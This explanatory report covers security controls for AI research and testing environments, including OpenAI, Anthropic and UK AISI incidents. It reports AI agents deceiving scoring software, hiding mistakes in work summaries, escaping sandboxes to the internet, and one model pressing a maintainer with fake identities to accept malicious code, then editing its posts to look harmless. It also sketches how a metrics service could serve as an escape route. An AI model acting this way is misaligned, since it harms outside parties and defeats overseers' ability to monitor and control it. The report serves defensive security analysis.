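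Outside investigators may also need access. Anthropic has agreed to let METR examine transcripts from outside the period of its incidents, and to let employees share confidential information with the investigators. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. Employees should know in advance that people outside the company may read their sessions.

### What monitoring costs

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference computing it covers, although the figure varies widely between workloads. Inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights. If inference accounts for half the computing in a training run, monitoring adds about 10 per cent to the total. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview quoted by the newsletter thezvi that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new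 monitoring systems.

That is a substantial expense for a company whose research depends on computing power, and a competitor could move faster by avoiding it. Smaller organisations could start with the alerts that do not depend on routine, which need ordinary logs and a few fixed rules rather than a second model. They could reserve the expensive monitoring for agents that run with safeguards off or can reach valuable systems. A company that buys access to another company's model usually cannot inspect the model's internal activity, so it has to rely on tool calls, outputs and whatever reasoning the supplier reveals.

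### Reasoning that models may stop revealing

Monitoring a model's reasoning works only while the model writes down what it is doing, as models often do at present. OpenAI found that the models that tried to deceive its scoring software were "highly explicit" about it in their reasoning, and saw little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers.

This may not last. Long-running agents write summaries of their work so that they can continue when they run out of space for the full record. Mediafax reports that some instances of GPT-5.6 Sol put instructions in these summaries to conceal mistakes or bad behaviour. OpenAI detected this in 2.15 per cent of monitored summaries during Sol's training, and in 0.27 per cent during GPT-6 Astra's. The fall could mean that Astra hides fewer mistakes, or that it writes fewer such instructions down.

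If developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, it may learn to cheat less, but it may instead learn to cheat without mentioning it, which would make the cheating harder to detect. One precaution is to keep some monitors entirely out of training, so that the model has no opportunity to learn what they detect.

Neither infrastructure logs nor OpenAI's detectors of internal activity depend on written reasoning, though the detectors may miss behaviour unlike the examples their designers used. An organisation can also use the logs to test the reasoning, by comparing what each agent wrote in a sample of runs with the connections and sign-ins on record. If an agent used a credential that its reasoning never mentioned, staff should stop treating that model's reasoning as a complete account of its actions.

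## What equal discipline means for a research environment

Access reviews, short-lived credentials and monitoring all cost time or computing power, so an organisation has to decide how much of each a particular research system needs. Telling staff to apply "the same discipline as production" does not settle this, because the phrase can mean at least three things:

- identical controls, where research systems follow the production rulebook to the letter;
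- equal assurance, where research systems must be as safe as production systems but engineers may choose other ways to make them so;
- graded controls, where strictness depends on what the model can do and what it can reach, whatever the environment is called.

These give very different answers for a student's experiment, a cluster that holds an unreleased model, and a hacking test.

### An offline notebook

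A notebook here is a document in which a researcher writes and runs code a few lines at a time. Suppose a student uses one to train a small model on old novels, on a computer that has no network connection and holds no credentials for other systems.

Identical controls would make no sense here. Production rules usually require a second person to approve each change, and the student might change her code fifty times in an afternoon. At ten minutes per approval, she would wait more than eight hours to prevent mistakes that could waste an afternoon at most.

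Equal assurance makes more sense as equal expected harm, which is the chance of a failure multiplied by the damage it would do, than as an equal chance of failure. Making failure as unlikely everywhere as it is in production would require a student to guard her novels as closely as a bank guards its payments. Suppose a company accepts one production breach a century at a cost of $10 million, or $100,000 a year on average. To stay within the same expected harm, a notebook whose failure costs $1,000 could fail up to 100 times a year, while a cluster whose loss would cost $1 billion could fail only once in 10,000 years.

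The figures are invented, and nobody can show that a computer system will stay secure for 10,000 years, but they illustrate how defining equal assurance by expected harm leads to graded controls. The grading sets how safe a system must be, and engineers choose how to meet that requirement. For the notebook, it is enough to confirm that the computer is offline and holds no credentials, and to check again if anyone connects it or loads a more capable model.

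### A cluster with unreleased weights

Production rules fit a cluster holding the weights of an unreleased model much better than they fit training environments that change constantly. The cluster needs named owners, approval for administrator rights and logs that nobody can alter. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer wrote in September 2026 that thousands of researchers build, modify and test the company's training environments, which need access to many different resources and tools. Requiring formal approval for every change would stop much of that work.

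Engineers could also protect the weights by limiting how much data can leave the cluster. If the weights take up two terabytes and the cluster can send out only one gigabyte a day, copying them out would take about 2,000 days. Researchers could still change their code freely under this limit.

But this limit would do almost nothing to protect outsiders. The OpenAI agent that got online in September sent only about 20 short queries, and an attack on another company may not need to send much more data than that. Equal assurance therefore has to cover each kind of harm separately, and a cluster that protects its weights well may still need strict controls on where its agents can connect.

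### A hacking evaluation with safeguards off

Production rules would require a hacking evaluation to use the production classifiers, which would block the test itself. They would also allow it an internet connection, because most production systems need one to serve customers. That is too loose for a hacking evaluation, because production defences mainly stop attacks from outside and the program most likely to attack is already inside the environment.

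An evaluation that runs a model without production settings needs a much stricter boundary than production does. OpenAI's preliminary tests suggested that those settings cut break-ins outside the task to less than one per cent of the baseline. If so, a model without them breaks in more than 100 times as often. Assuming every attempt has the same chance of getting past the sandbox and the network controls, these have to fail less than a hundredth as often for the evaluation to be as safe as production. The factor of 100 is illustrative, because OpenAI's tests covered only one kind of task.

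Production record-keeping carries over to research environments unchanged. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that each evaluation should leave the sort of record companies keep when they update a live system: which version ran, under which configuration, who approved it and what changed. Irregular, the company that built the exercises behind Anthropic's three incidents, later traced its customers' disclosures to a single fault in one scenario. Without such records, an evaluator in that position could not tell its other customers whether the fault had affected their tests too.

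### Open internet access at the UK's AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran an evaluation of this kind in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve exercises on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI switched off the developers' hacking classifiers and left the internet connection open, partly so the models could download tools.

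Agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet across ten runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them, both in one run, and Mythos 5 took the other 17 in nine of its 43 runs, or about one run in five. Anthropic found break-ins in only about one run in 23,500, but the two rates are not directly comparable because AISI also counted milder actions and gave its agents open internet access.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also left messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence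 of real harm, though it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

No agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. The isolation protected only AISI, because the open connection left everyone else exposed.

AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, but it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Graded controls fail in this way when nobody reviews the grade after setting it. Detection was also slow. The activity began on 25 July, and the security team noticed it on 28 July only because an agent had used Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert.

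AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default. It is giving its cyber ranges the detailed network controls that its other evaluations already had. It is also adding monitoring that can block an action during a run. It will check that each task can be solved in the intended way, because a faulty prompt had led some agents to believe that they could succeed only by going outside the exercise. On 1 October, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

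### The Australian guidance of November 2026

On 12 November, the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, published *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), which gives advice on tests like AISI's. It covers tests of hacking ability, and tests of AI for use in cyber defence, where the agent can run code or has tools, credentials or network access. It also covers tests in which staff have weakened or disabled the model's safeguards. It does not cover production environments.

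The agency has therefore written separate rules for testing instead of extending a production rulebook. It selects tests by what the agent can reach and how much the model's own safeguards restrain the agent, so the controls are in effect graded. The rules would not cover the student's notebook.

Its main advice is to:

- work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access;
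- limit permissions, and use short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly;
- rehearse emergency shutdowns, and make sure operators can isolate systems or stop a test;
- fix the weaknesses that tests and incidents reveal, and use the lessons in later tests.

Because agents can often renew their credentials, revoking credentials quickly matters more here than giving them short lifetimes. The first item should cover what an agent can learn as well as what it can do. In April, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out which organisation was testing it, inferred the identity of one of the operators and pieced together part of the research history, despite countermeasures.

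The agency also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. AISI had not prompted its agents to leave outsiders alone, because it thought models with safety training didn't need the instruction. The instruction is easy to add and may help, but network controls should enforce it too.

The guidance is mainly for the senior leaders who authorise testing, which is sensible because a researcher who wants a realistic result is poorly placed to decide how much risk strangers should bear.

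### Isolation at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI changed its research environment after July. By 18 August, it had reduced standing privileges, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and required stronger sandboxes for code that models write and for software that could be compromised while processing a model's output. It also redesigned its network so that taking over one workload or service does not give an agent internet access, which agents had gained through the package store. OpenAI applies the strictest requirements to its Astra models and to all hacking-related work, so it too grades its controls by capability.

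On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it had also removed live internet access from the training of its most advanced models. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes the company describing an "offline world", a stored copy of the web where models can still learn to search, browse and use applications. Agents may communicate only with other approved agents. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", so some evaluations may still use it.

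OpenAI surrounds this environment with three barriers: a sandbox that restricts the model's privileges, a virtual machine that separates the job from the underlying computer, and a perimeter that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* quotes OpenAI's requirement that the boundary hold even against "sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it". That is a higher standard than most production systems have to meet, because their designers don't expect the company's own software to try to get out.

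According to its November account of the three stages, OpenAI relies most on isolation during research. Isolation is less effective once employees connect the model to their everyday tools, so the company then relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding software. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

This is equal assurance in practice. The controls differ at each stage, and OpenAI itself judges whether the combination is sufficient. Its Safety Advisory Group may review that judgement, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. The review has to be demanding because a model's effective access grows suddenly when it enters internal deployment.

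Anthropic began limiting its newest models' access to the live internet two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*, which relays a TechCrunch report. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* describes the change more narrowly, saying that Anthropic removed live web access from its internal evaluations, so the limit may not extend to training.

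### Support services as routes out

A cluster without web access still needs services to collect performance figures, store logs and check who is signing in. OpenAI kept outside connections for these purposes after the Hugging Face incident, then had teams of agents look for weaknesses in them. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found vulnerabilities "in almost every one of these services" and that these vulnerabilities gave them limited internet access.

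A simple metrics service could provide such a route. Each training job reports its speed and memory use to a collector, which forwards the figures to an outside charting company. The collector takes the destination address from the job's message, so an agent that writes its own message can make the collector contact a different address. If the collector returns an error containing the first line of the reply, the agent can read data from the internet one line at a time.

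Stricter discipline usually adds services that agents may be able to contact, such as a credential broker, a server that issues workload identities, a policy service, a log store and a monitor. Some of these hold powerful credentials, so a security team that installs them without reviewing them may widen the agents' effective access while trying to narrow it.

For each support service, a reviewer should find out what it accepts from agents, where it can send data, which credentials it holds and what it returns. The safest services send data only to addresses that agents cannot change. An authentication service may be able to run entirely inside the cluster. Logs can leave through hardware that passes data only outward. This one-way hardware would have stopped the September escape, because the agent needed the chatbot's replies. However, an agent could still hide stolen data in the logs.

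OpenAI patched the services, tightened its network restrictions and told the suppliers what it had found. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, summarises the company's guidelines of 29 September, which recommend attacking every service that a model could reach during training, including the stored copy of the web. The stored copy is worth attacking because a cache that fetched missing pages on request would have the same weakness as the package store.

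Some routes to the internet will probably remain. TechCentral.ie reports that OpenAI considers complete isolation impractical for now, since some monitoring and testing need outside connections. OpenAI's attacking agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors. This is weaker than finding no route at all because it relies partly on monitoring, and in September staff took two and a half hours to act on what the monitoring showed. Someone must still give the order to stop a research job, but OpenAI has since built a central control that then stops the job's model output within 35 seconds.

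### What the rules require before release

The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001, the best-known international standard for managing information security, includes a control for separating development, testing and production environments and securing all three. The standard is voluntary, and each organisation uses a risk assessment to decide which controls apply to it. Separation mainly stops a test from disturbing the organisation's own live service, so a company could comply fully and still run a test that reaches another organisation's live service.

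The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show compliance with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models and covers security before release as well as after. The provisions on insider threats also cover models that might copy themselves out or sabotage work, which comes close to treating a model as a privileged user.

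California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is binding. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights and how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of internal use. But the law sets no technical standard for sandboxes or credentials. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The Hugging Face break-in did far less damage. "Internal use" also most naturally describes employees working with a model, so it is less clear how far the duty covers training runs.

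OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets obligations under the Californian law and the EU code, with sections on security and incident response. Its older framework matters more for research because, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, while a model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. A model just below the Critical line could therefore go through months of training and testing before the requirement for safeguards during development applied. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would revise the framework to bring safeguards for training and deployment together.

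On 12 October 2026, the UK's AI minister announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would address loss of control over AI and cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Near misses are especially useful evidence about research environments. OpenAI's alert of 27 June was one, and Hugging Face could have learned of it two weeks before the attack. The effect of the amendments will depend largely on which organisations the final law covers.

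### What strictness costs

The most visible drawback is paused work. After the July incident, OpenAI stopped every research job in which a frontier model could run code or use tools with internet access, and decided case by case which could resume. It later paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and in September it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. In mid-August, many Astra jobs were still waiting for a secure environment. Some of these were presumably safety research, since OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. Strict rules can therefore delay work that might make models safer.

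Strict controls account for only part of this. The September halt followed an escape, so better isolation might have prevented it. Rebuilding a working research environment also costs more than designing it securely from the start. But a new laboratory would still have to pay for secure design and testing. In testing, OpenAI's agents used hundreds of billions of tokens looking for weaknesses, which few smaller organisations could afford.

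Isolation can also make tests less realistic. Real attackers have internet access, and AISI allowed it in its evaluations so that they would reflect what such attackers could do. A stored copy of the web does not change or respond to input as a live site does. If isolation causes a test to understate what a model can do, the developer may release the model with too few safeguards, leaving the public less safe.

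Equal discipline includes asking what a test needs the internet for. AISI's agents needed to download tools, and a short list of approved download sites might have been enough. Simulated companies can stand in for real targets. A few evaluations may still need live access, and someone with the power to stop those runs should watch them as they happen.

Staff may also work around rules that slow them down. A researcher whose approved environment lacks a software package might copy her data to a less secure machine. The official environment would then look safe partly because the risky work had moved elsewhere. Nobody seems to have good figures on how often this happens in AI laboratories. Graded controls reduce the temptation, because someone working with a small model has few rules to avoid. Providing ready-made secure environments and measuring how long approvals take also help.

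Full physical isolation would be the most disruptive option. The OpenAI security engineer complained that almost every one of his posts drew five to ten comments telling the company to just unplug its models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that disconnecting AI data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He also questioned whether the safety benefit would justify the burden if only one company did this.

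OpenAI's current arrangement is less extreme, because it blocks the agents' routes to the internet without requiring researchers to live beside the machines. A developer could reserve full physical isolation for its few most dangerous tests and run them in one small facility that staff visit when needed. Adler's point about acting alone is harder to answer, because a competitor that keeps its models online avoids the expense, and neither SB 53 nor the EU code expressly requires it to disconnect them.
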